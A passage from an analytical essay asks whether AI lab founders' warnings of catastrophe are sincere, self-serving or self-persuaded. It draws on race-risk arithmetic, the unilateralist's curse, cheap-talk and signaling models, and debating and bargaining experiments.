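If a new competitor also makes everyone else hurry, and this adds half a percentage point to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 20.2%. The founder meant to save 24 million lives on average, but founding the lab instead leads to 16 million more deaths on average. Founding a lab reduces the risk only if the lab's chance of leading, multiplied by its safety advantage, exceeds the risk it adds by speeding up the race. The table shows what happens when the founder changes one or two of the estimates.

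| Assumption | Chance the new lab leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if others lead | Added by a faster race | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds the lab | none | n/a | 20% | none | 20% |
| Founding has no effect on the race | 10% | 17% | 20% | none | 19.7% |
| Founding speeds up the race | 10% | 17% | 20% | 0.5 points | 20.2% |
| The founder is more confident of leading | 20% | 17% | 20% | 0.5 points | 19.9% |
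| Other labs adopt the new lab's safety research | 10% | 17% | 19% | 0.5 points | 19.3% |

Nobody can measure these numbers, and a founder has reasons to estimate all of them in the project's favor. Investors and recruits want to hear that the company can win. A founder who wants money, fame or fascinating work will find it easy to believe that the lab would be much safer than its rivals. The harm from a faster race falls on everyone and is hard to trace to any one company. In the example, raising the lab's chance of leading from 10% to 20% is enough to turn a harmful project into a helpful one.

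The last row of the table is closest to Anthropic's case, since its research could help even if the company never leads. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak found this part of *Core views* unpersuasive because Anthropic did not explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. He was also troubled that the document omitted the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to go faster. Anthropic did concede there that its belief in rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development", but Matuschak's complaint was about whether the company would behave as it intended.

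Musk now thinks he misjudged how OpenAI would affect the AI race. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, but that this ended up accelerating the race. He cited Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and built another leading lab. Musk had just lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and runs a competitor, so he is a poor witness to its faults, but he is more credible here because he was describing his own mistake. Acceleration is also a natural result of his argument for backing OpenAI, because anyone who distrusts the existing labs can use the same argument to justify starting another.

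### Why the people who act are the optimists

Many people who believed in AGI's power could have reasoned this way, but only a few started companies, and those few are unlikely to be typical. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a simple model. Several people can each start a project that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for the world, and each goes ahead only if the project seems to do more good than harm. Each person's estimate of the project's value is its true value, *V*, plus a random error. With *N* people and errors whose cumulative distribution is *F*, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

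If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a person acting alone has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, even though the average may be quite accurate. The curse arises because any one person can act for everyone, although nobody in the model is selfish or generally biased towards optimism.

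One of the paper's historical examples closely resembles the founders' argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an unprecedentedly powerful explosion, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

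The effect is stronger when many people consider the same step. Suppose that 100 people each estimate how much good they would do by founding an AI lab, that the true effect is zero, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. Their average estimate will be close to zero, but the highest should be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If founding a company is so difficult that only people with estimates above two standard deviations do it, about two of the 100 will become founders, and they will overestimate their effect by about 2.4 standard deviations on average. Even if these founders are entirely honest, an observer who met only them would hear a very optimistic account of what a new lab could do.

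The real founders' errors were not independent, since they knew one another and read the same books. Shared errors bring the founders' estimates closer to those of their circle, but the whole circle may then be wrong. Founding a lab also takes money and talent, so founders differ from other people in more than their high estimates.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back. In one version of their model, people should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if two of them could act, and above 1 if four could. Experienced bidders at auctions similarly bid below their own valuation, because the winner is usually whoever has overvalued the item most. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support such restraint. That is a good reason to doubt the advice, but the people who act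 will still tend to have the highest estimates, whether or not their actions benefit the world.

The model fits AI labs badly in one respect. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever undertakes it, whereas founders think a lab's value depends on who runs it. Van den Steen (2004) deals with this kind of belief in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*. He considers people who reason correctly but start from different beliefs and choose the action that seems most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. As a result, they expect to outperform others more often than they should and are too sure of their estimates. They also tend to credit their successes to their own choice and blame their failures on outside causes.

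Suppose several researchers each choose among a few plans for making AGI safe. Each picks the plan that looks best to them, which is often one they overrate. They expect their rivals to do worse, because those rivals are pursuing plans they have already rejected. All of them can sincerely believe their own lab is the safest, though at most one of them is right.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper in Psychological Science, reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, much as this account would suggest. Apparently, they did not allow for people's tendency to choose options they have overestimated. On this theory, the error exists before the choice, so a founder could be overoptimistic before having a company to defend.

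### The evidence from other entrepreneurs

Founders of ordinary companies are optimistic. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 American entrepreneurs. 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or better, and a third considered success certain, but only 39% gave businesses like theirs odds that good. This gap is more revealing than the high hopes because the entrepreneurs were judging similar businesses more harshly than their own. However, the survey covered people who had already started their companies, and some may have become confident only after committing themselves.

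An experiment can test people before they commit. In Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), players decided whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of winners. The winners shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so five surplus entrants wiped out the group's profits. The entrants' rankings depended on chance in some rounds and on their skill at a quiz in others. More players entered when skill decided the outcome. This difference was larger among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

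AI founders may overestimate how much more careful they are than their competitors. A founder who cares about safety may be more careful than the average technology executive, but other founders also entered the field because they thought themselves unusually careful.

The comparison has limits. Players may prefer to gamble on things they feel good at, whatever they think of their odds. Later market-entry experiments found that too many people enter easy contests and too few enter hard ones, because people facing a hard task tend to overrate others even more than themselves. Making a superintelligent machine safe looks very hard. If founders saw it that way, they should have been modest about their relative skill, so those who founded labs may have thought the problem easier than other believers did.

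Together, the selection models and the studies of entrepreneurs predict that founders will share other believers' view of AGI's power but be more confident in their own lab's safety. The history of the labs is at least consistent with this, since their founders disagreed much more about whom to trust with AGI than about how powerful it would be. Musk helped found OpenAI because he did not trust Google with AGI. He says Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership.

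### Would a frightened person build it?

The obvious objection is that someone who really feared extinction from AGI would not help build it. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. MIRI accuses OpenAI of treating uncertainty about the danger as permission to proceed.

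Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI founders with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. An engineer who saw a 10 to 25% chance that a bridge would kill someone would refuse to build it, and the bridge would not be built. But a founder who thinks AGI is inevitable believes they can choose only whether to help build it. The comparison is therefore a much weaker criticism of founders who could not have prevented AGI by abstaining than of those who could.

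The safety case for starting a lab is strongest for someone who thinks the danger is serious but believes that care could reduce it a lot. Someone who sees no danger has no safety reason to start one. If they are instead nearly certain of disaster, they cannot expect their own lab to do much better than its rivals, so even a small acceleration of the race outweighs the benefit. In *Core views*, Anthropic similarly expects its safety techniques to matter most if the problem is difficult but soluble. If the problem proves insoluble, Anthropic wrote, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and its own role would be to sound the alarm.

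This helps explain why the founders went ahead despite the advice that Yudkowsky and Soares say they gave them. But in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), written the day OpenAI launched, Soares said he was excited to see it join the field and hoped for future collaborations. Six years later he added a correction, saying he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and had written only from the optimism. Soares may well have argued against the plan in private, but readers at the time would have taken his post for an endorsement.

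The founders reply that if they abstained, the danger would remain and there would be one fewer careful developer. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's strategy a bet that it is better to take part and try to shape AI's development than to abstain. They accept that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. The founders' argument answers the charge that they cannot really be afraid, but it does less to explain why they did not work on making civilisation more coordinated instead. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who justify racing by saying that China would otherwise get there first ought at least to propose a treaty. They add that nobody gave China as the reason when OpenAI began, and they suspect that it is a later excuse. They may be right about China, but Musk was already worried in 2015 that Google would get there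 first.

Musk has since shown that fear of AGI and a belief that it is inevitable can be enough to make someone build it, even without much confidence that they will do it more safely than others. In June 2025 he said that he had dragged his feet on AI because he did not want to make the Terminator real, then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He preferred participating to being a spectator. He thought that the outcome would most likely be good, but said that if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

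## Why does a common cause make sincerity and advantage hard to tell apart?

Someone who founds a lab because they believe in AGI's power soon owns shares in it and has a reputation that depends on it. From then on they may have two reasons to warn of catastrophe, and either could lead them to give the same speech. Four causal links connect the belief, the company and the warning:

- The power belief leads some people to found labs.
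- The power belief leads many of the same people to warn of catastrophe.
- Founding a lab gives the founder a stake, which may be a further reason to warn.
- The stake may also change what the founder believes.

The common-cause explanation and the hype explanation can both be true of one person, and either would make lab founders warn about AI more than other technologists do.

### Two effects of one cause

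In *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, Hofer-Szabó quotes an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in which both lamps in a room suddenly go out. Both bulbs are unlikely to have burned out at the same moment, so a sensible person looks for a blown fuse.

Reichenbach turned this habit of thought into a principle in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains it as follows. Suppose that events *A* and *B* occur together more often than they would by chance, and that neither causes the other. Then they have an earlier common cause, *C*, and the association between them disappears among the cases in which *C* occurred:

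*p*(*A* and *B* | *C*) = *p*(*A* | *C*) × *p*(*B* | *C*)

The correlation between the two effects also disappears among cases where their common cause, *C*, did not occur. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Anyone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the coming storm from the barometer. Air pressure is a confounder, a factor that makes two others go together though neither causes the other.

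Suppose belief in AGI's power is the only link between founding an AI lab and warning of catastrophe. Then someone who already knew a person's beliefs about AGI's power could not predict that person's warnings any better by learning that they had founded a lab.

Philosophers dispute whether the principle holds without exception, especially in quantum physics. A more practical limit is that it applies to patterns, not single cases. Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose two leading actors often eat together. Suppose their food is tainted 10% of the time, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill 17% of the time. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the shared meals raise this to 7.3%. When both are ill, the chance that the food was tainted is about 88%, so roughly one such night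 in eight is a coincidence. Similarly, the common-cause explanation could be right about lab founders as a group and wrong about a particular founder.

### Selection without a change of mind

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 500 of 10,000 technologists hold the power belief. Suppose also that 60% of these believers fear catastrophe, compared with 2% of everyone else, and that 2% of believers start an AI lab, compared with 0.05% of everyone else.

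| | Believers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologists | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Those who fear catastrophe | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| Lab founders | 10 | 4.75 | 14.75 |
| Founders who fear catastrophe | 6 | 0.095 | 6.095 |

The fractions of a person are averages over many such groups. About 41% of the founders fear catastrophe, compared with 4.9% of technologists in general. Founders are more than eight times as likely to fear it, even though founding a lab changed nobody's mind and nobody is lying.

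The gap depends heavily on how much more likely believers are than other people to start labs. In the example, they start labs at 40 times the rate of other people. At ten times the rate, 22% of founders would be afraid, and at equal rates the gap would vanish. But a large difference is plausible, since starting a company to build AGI makes little sense to someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

This kind of selection probably affects employees too. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) reported that company leaders expected AGI soon, while most academics in the field doubted that existing methods would produce it. Over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought it unlikely that scaling up those methods would be enough. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University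 suggested that the disagreement might only reflect career choices, because researchers who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. If so, academics are also a selected group, and their doubts are not a neutral standard for judging how much the companies exaggerate.

### Comparing people with the same beliefs

If the common-cause explanation is right, founders and non-founders who believe equally strongly in AGI's power should warn equally often, which could in principle be tested. In the example, 60% of believers are afraid whether or not they have founded a lab. If founders warned more often than equally convinced people without a stake, the most obvious explanation would be their stake.

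Even this comparison could mislead, because some influences make founders warn less. Founders tend to be more optimistic about their own lab than other believers are, and their lawyers may want them to keep quiet. These influences could cancel out the effect of any financial motive to warn more, so that founders and other believers warn at equal rates.

The bigger difficulty is finding people who believe equally strongly in AGI's power. Outsiders learn what founders believe mainly from what they say, much of which is warnings. A researcher who counted warnings as proof of belief would classify every founder who warned as a believer, including any who didn't mean it. Predictions of when AGI will arrive are a slightly better measure, but investors may reward those too.

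An imperfect measure of belief can also create a false appearance of hype. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 80% of the believers in the example but wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as believers. It would label 875 people as believers, 475 of them wrongly. Hardly any of the mislabelled people would have founded labs, so including them would lower the share who are afraid much more among non-founders than among founders. About 58% of the founders labelled as believers would be afraid, against 28% of the non-founders. A researcher who compared only people labelled as believers would therefore still find founders about twice as likely to be afraid, even though founding a lab had no effect on anyone's fear.

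There may also be more than one common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when two factors each cause both events, the events are still somewhat associated after one factor is held fixed. People who enjoy attention, for example, may be more likely both to start ambitious companies and to make dramatic statements, whatever they think of AGI. The encyclopedia's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that a factor can also meet Reichenbach's conditions without being a cause. Having owned an early copy of *Superintelligence* might predict both founding a lab and warning of catastrophe quite well, but buying the book would not have led a sceptic to found one.

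Some people look at timing instead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) observed that the two companies were repeating old safety pledges at a convenient moment, soon after both had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. By contrast, a LessWrong post, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …*, notes that Amodei published a very hopeful essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", in 2024, while Anthropic was raising a lot of money.

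Neither coincidence is strong evidence. According to The Star, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks, and they have needed new capital for most of their existence, so nearly anything their leaders say will come shortly before a launch or a funding round. Investment in AI and alarm about AI have also grown together, but long trends like these are weak evidence too. Hofer-Szabó recounts an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rise for two centuries. They are strongly associated, but nobody thinks the sea level affects the price of bread. It would be stronger evidence if a founder's warnings repeatedly became louder before funding rounds and quieter after them.

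### How much a warning reveals

Suppose an observer thinks a founder is equally likely to fear catastrophe or not. A founder who fears it would warn in public with probability 0.6, since some frightened people keep quiet. A founder who doesn't would warn with probability 0.5, since a warning might be good for business. A warning is therefore 1.2 times as likely if the founder is sincere (0.6 divided by 0.5). Multiplying even odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.2 to 1, so a warning should raise the observer's confidence that the founder fears catastrophe from 50% to about 55%. Silence should lower it only to about 44%.

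Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the same observer's confidence to 83%. The table shows the results for observers who start with different opinions.

| Confidence in the founder's sincerity beforehand | After a warning (ratio 1.2) | After stronger evidence (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |

A sceptic and an admirer who hear the same warning both have good reason to roughly keep their existing views, which may be why the argument over hype has lasted so long. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who watches the models improve all day and regards the danger as a plain fact. Critics see a company warning of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed up AI, and they take its warnings as "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks,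 then releasing bigger models* gives a charitable and an uncharitable reading of the labs' policy papers and finds both plausible.

Repeating the warning does not make a founder's sincerity much easier to judge. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together have a ratio of about 6. But ten speeches by one founder are not independent, because someone who has decided to warn, for whatever reason, will probably do it again.

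The ratio of 1.2 assumes that warnings may be good for business. If warnings only harmed a company, a founder who was not afraid would seldom give one. If the probability of such a founder giving a warning were 0.12 instead of 0.5, the ratio would be 5, and the same speech would be fairly strong evidence of sincerity. How strongly a warning indicates sincerity therefore depends on whether warnings help business, which is unsettled.

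### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if nobody can verify it and it affects the speaker only through how listeners respond. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant whose employer has a demanding job and an easy one. Suppose Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high, and miserable in the demanding job if it is low. She then has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

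In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cases where the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. They showed that the speaker will then be vague, in effect revealing only a range that contains the truth. In their model, talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

For example, suppose a founder knows how powerful a technology will be on a scale from 0 to 100, and investors consider every value equally likely. The founder wants investors to overestimate it by 10 points but no more, since they will be angry if the technology falls far short of their estimate. Investors can't trust an exact figure, because the founder would always add something to it. But they can trust the founder to choose between two vague messages, "modest" for below 30 and "enormous" for above 30. Investors will guess the middle of the range, which is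 15 if they hear "modest" and 65 if they hear "enormous". A founder whose technology is really at 20 wants them to guess 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the founder does better by telling the truth. But if the founder wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no message would be credible.

A founder's general claim that AGI will be enormously powerful may therefore deserve more trust than the same founder's forecast of the year it will arrive. We cannot determine from the mathematics how strongly any real founder is tempted to exaggerate.

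Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring cheap talk entirely is always consistent with rationality, but they consider this an absurd way to treat people who share a language. Listeners normally start from what the words mean and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Critics of AI companies are right to ask this. If the answer is that the company profits, they should give the warning less weight, but the profit doesn't prove that the warning is a lie. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. In one bargaining experiment, participants who could talk to each other made better deals than ruthless negotiators could in theory, apparently because some told the truth when lying would have earned them more.

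### One warning, several audiences

A company's warning about AI reaches investors, potential recruits and regulators at the same time, and each may reward it for a different reason. Investors may hear mainly that the technology is powerful. Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that investors found the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Researchers who fear AGI would presumably rather work for someone who shares their fear, and those who merely want to work on something important may find the same warning attractive. A regulator may ask the company for advice, or trust it more than a competitor that denies there is a problem. A commenter on worldspiritsockpuppet thinks risk is a convenient subject for chief executives because talking about it doesn't seem obviously self-serving.

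In an interview with Barfield, Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt paraphrased the companies as telling the public that AI is so dangerous that only they can operate it, and that they will make this sacrifice on everyone's behalf. The public then depends on them. A founder could sincerely believe a similar argument, that a careful lab should lead the race.

Some listeners may instead punish whoever gives the warning. Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric as they faced personal attacks. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, members of Congress from both parties called for controls on AI. Axios described the labs as in full panic over the public's dislike of AI and afraid that politicians would rush to stop them.

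An audience that punishes exaggeration can make a public statement more credible. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) consider a firm that wants a good credit rating and low wage demands. Its lenders can't trust a private report of high profits, and its union can't trust a private report of low ones. If the firm reports to both at once, overstating profits would invite higher wage demands and understating them would hurt its credit rating, so it may do best by telling the truth.

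Their model applies to an AI company that can describe its technology as either dangerously powerful or ordinary. Suppose that if the technology is powerful, saying so earns the company 5 units from investors and costs it 3 in new regulation, so it gains 2 by telling the truth. If the technology is ordinary, a false claim of power earns only 3, because investors will soon be disappointed, and costs 4 in regulation. The company would lose 1 by lying, so it tells the truth again. If it met each group privately, it would claim power to investors and deny it to regulators, whether or not the technology was powerful. But if regulators respond to warnings with admiration, or with rules that mainly burden competitors, the false claim no longer costs the company anything, and it will call its technology dangerously powerful whether or not that is true.

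The silence of some AI companies about extinction is hard to interpret. Most heads of Big Tech firms avoided the subject, which made Lovely doubt that talking about it was good for business. The LessWrong post on AI chief executives makes the same point about Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, though xAI is an odd choice because its founder, Musk, has warned of extinction for years. On the common-cause explanation, the companies differ because their leaders believe different things. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has ridiculed the "doomers". But the companies might also differ if the warnings were marketing. A reputation as the careful lab is worth more if other labs seem careless, and a company that gives its models away gains little from the idea that they are too dangerous to share.

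### What makes a signal costly

If sincere and insincere people can say the same words equally easily, we can look at actions that require sacrifice instead, but *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that sacrifice alone is not enough. In its main example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A given amount of education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort as the others, and doesn't improve anyone's work. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, and 1 to everyone else.

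Suppose this level of education costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. The less productive worker would have 0.5 left after paying for it, so he is better off accepting the lower wage. The more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so he gets the education. Employers can then identify productive workers by their education, but only because it costs the others more. If it cost everyone the same, both kinds of worker would make the same choice and employers couldn't tell them apart.

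An action therefore reveals a founder's fear only if a founder who was not afraid would find it too expensive. The LessWrong post counts safety research and delayed releases as costly signals. Both cost money, but safety research may also make a product more reliable and easier to sell to cautious customers. To the extent that it does, a founder with no fear of extinction would pay for it too.

A company may give up even less by making a conditional offer. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. A frightened company that expected less careful rivals to race ahead would want these conditions, but a company that wanted only to look responsible could make the same offer, confident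 that its rivals would not accept. The Next Web remarks that calling for international coordination "costs nothing", which is roughly true unless others accept and the company has to slow down.

Some statements are riskier to falsify than ordinary talk, though they demand less of the speaker than action does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats freely invented claims and fully verifiable ones as two ends of a continuum. A share prospectus is well towards the verifiable end, since companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) attributes the warning to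 securities law, which requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong. Leaving out a risk that executives have discussed for years could be expensive, and including it does little harm, so a cautious lawyer would include it whether or not anyone at the company was afraid.

### Why profit does not prove motive

Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares despite the warning in the prospectus, and perhaps partly because of it. Even if the warning did attract them, that would not show why the company's leaders talk about extinction. Similarly, in Spence's model, employers may reward students for getting an education even if the students don't think of it as a signal.

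A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof is about to collapse will earn money if the homeowner believes it. The roofer may still be honest, and may know more about roofs than anyone else on the street. The payment is a good reason to get a second opinion. To find out whether the warning was strategic, the homeowner would have to know whether the roofer would have given it even if a competitor were getting the job.

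Someone who sincerely warns about AGI may be unable to avoid helping the companies that build it. A commenter on *AGI Hype*, an essay about how industry benefits from policymakers' focus on existential risk, asks what someone should do if they believe that AGI is near, that it could kill everyone and that people should therefore stop building it. Policymakers and funders seem to accept that AGI is near but treat the call to stop building it as meaningless, so the speaker ends up advertising the companies they want to stop. Anyone who inferred the speaker's motives from these effects would conclude that they were working for the industry.

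Founders who mean what they say may still be speaking strategically, because people choose which of their sincere beliefs to talk about. A founder might worry equally about extinction and about the use of copyrighted books in training, but mention only extinction because it makes the product sound impressive. A company can also choose which employees speak to the public. If 20 of a lab's 100 employees feared extinction, its press office could offer interviews with those 20 when alarm was useful and with the other 80 when it was not. The public would then hear what suited the company even if every employee spoke sincerely.

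### Why sincerity does not prove danger

Someone who discovers that a founder is cynical should stop counting that founder's warnings as evidence of danger, but has no reason to think AI is safer than they would have thought without the warnings. Similarly, a broken barometer doesn't make a storm less likely, because air pressure determines the weather whether or not the instrument measures it correctly.

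Even if every founder is sincere, the fact that most of them believe in AGI's power is very weak evidence that they are right. In the example with 10,000 technologists, about 68% of lab founders hold the power belief, compared with 5% of technologists in general. This difference arises only because believers are more likely to start labs, so it would be the same if AGI were impossible.

Founders see new models earlier than other believers do. Axios points out that the big labs work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months ahead. When founders say that AI is improving quickly, they may know something that outsiders don't. Their reports of recent progress are therefore better evidence than their agreement about AGI in general, but this early access doesn't show that they are sincere, because a cynical founder would have seen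 the same models.

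## Can running an AI company change what its founder believes?

Running an AI company could change its founder's beliefs through self-persuasion, which means coming to believe a claim because one's role or interests require arguing for it. A founder persuaded this way would be sincere in warning of catastrophe, even though the company's needs had shaped the belief. The warning need not be strategic, because a founder whose mind has really changed may keep warning after it stops bringing any benefit.

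Founders who had persuaded themselves of a new view would probably pass a lie detector test, so evidence of their honesty doesn't rule this out. Self-persuasion can't explain the fears that Legg, Musk and Altman voiced before they founded their labs, but it could explain how founders' views changed afterwards.

### What arguing for a side does to people

Lawyers tend to overrate their own side's chances in court. But lawyers choose whom to work for, so the optimism may have come before the job. Experimenters can test whether being on a side causes the optimism by assigning sides at random.

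In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. Organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers then asked the debaters how likely it was that relevant facts were true, and rewarded accurate answers. Debaters gave higher odds to facts that helped their own side, with a gap of 7.2 percentage points between the two sides. They also thought that teams arguing their side in other rooms were more likely to win, by 5.9 points. Overconfidence in their own skill can't explain this, because the question excluded their own debate. The way they divided money between charities hardly changed before the debate.

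Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly shrink or widen these gaps. The next day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as just after the debates. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts as less experienced ones, but equally biased about which side would win.

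Two of the three researchers had earlier tested whether people become more confident in themselves when they expect to persuade others. They gave 288 people an intelligence test, then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers they had done well. After that, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, with payments that rewarded honest answers. Those preparing to persuade interviewers estimated 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. That difference is not statistically significant if one unusually modest person is left out, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger one, 60.8% compared with 54.4%.

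When the researchers raised or lowered this confidence with partly random feedback, each extra percentage point raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people who expected to persuade others overrated their own performance, looked for information likely to flatter them, and became more persuasive as a result. An investor who backs the most convincing founder will therefore tend to pick one who believes the pitch, whether or not that founder believed it from the start.

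People who are paid more to make a claim sometimes believe it less. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than an unpaid group did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 is enough to justify a lie, while people paid $1 prefer to think they meant what they said. By that reasoning, a billionaire founder has less need to believe the company's pitch than a junior employee does. But in a later experiment on financial advice, included in a review by Schwardmann and colleagues, people who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. This suggests that people who back a claim with their own money may still have persuaded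 themselves to believe it.

### Reading the evidence from one side

Founders also have to interpret new evidence, and several experiments suggest that people's roles affect how they do this. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series in which one student plays an injured motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 and another plays the driver. Both read the same documents, then say what settlement would be fair and predict what a real judge awarded. In one version with 160 students, the motorcyclists' fair settlement was $17,710 higher than the drivers', and their predicted award was $14,527 higher. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to people evaluating the information selectively.

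*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a later version of the experiment, in which some students learned their role before reading the documents and others only after reading them and making their predictions. The researchers expected more bias in the first group, because reading selectively is easier than revising an unbiased estimate one has already made. They found a large difference. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found broadly similar results, though the effects were about half the original size.

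The AI founders have judged AI's dangers both with and without a company to defend. Altman considered the abstract case for danger when he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, before he had a lab. But he has studied all the evidence from ChatGPT and its successors while running the company that made them. If the experiments are a guide, his early opinion that AGI is dangerous in principle should be less biased than his later opinion of how dangerous OpenAI's models are.

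Knowing about the bias does not seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that people who had learned of it expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. Anthropic's admission in *Core views* that its work on AI might bias its beliefs is honest, but it therefore offers little protection. Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case worked much better. Among 49 pairs of business students, this exercise cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

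### From a debating hall to a company

These results make it likely that running a company affects what a founder believes, but they are little help in estimating how much. The 7.2-point gap in the debating study was between people arguing opposite sides, so the average debater moved only three or four points. A founder who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and moved that far would end up at about 16% or 24%. A shift of that size couldn't turn someone who considers AI the greatest threat to humanity into someone who expects it to be wonderful.

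Founders, though, spend years rather than 15 minutes making the same case to investors, recruits and journalists, and their colleagues have a stake in it too. No experiment has lasted that long, and the debating study followed people only until the next day. Founders also chose their side, and someone who already believes strongly in AGI's power has less room to become more convinced than a student assigned a side on a motion about freedom of movement in the EU.

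On average, the laboratory experiments found effects nearly five times as large as those at the debating competitions. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually polarising issues, or that journals may have favoured striking results. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a well-known study of self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and failed to reproduce its result, finding, if anything, a bias in the opposite direction.

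Most of these experiments study people arguing for a position, whereas a founder also owns part of the company. Schwardmann and colleagues mention one closer case, in which squatters who received legal title to their land more or less by chance came to hold more pro-market beliefs. They also cite evidence that managers misremember feedback on their past performance in ways that keep them overconfident.

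### Which way would a stake push?

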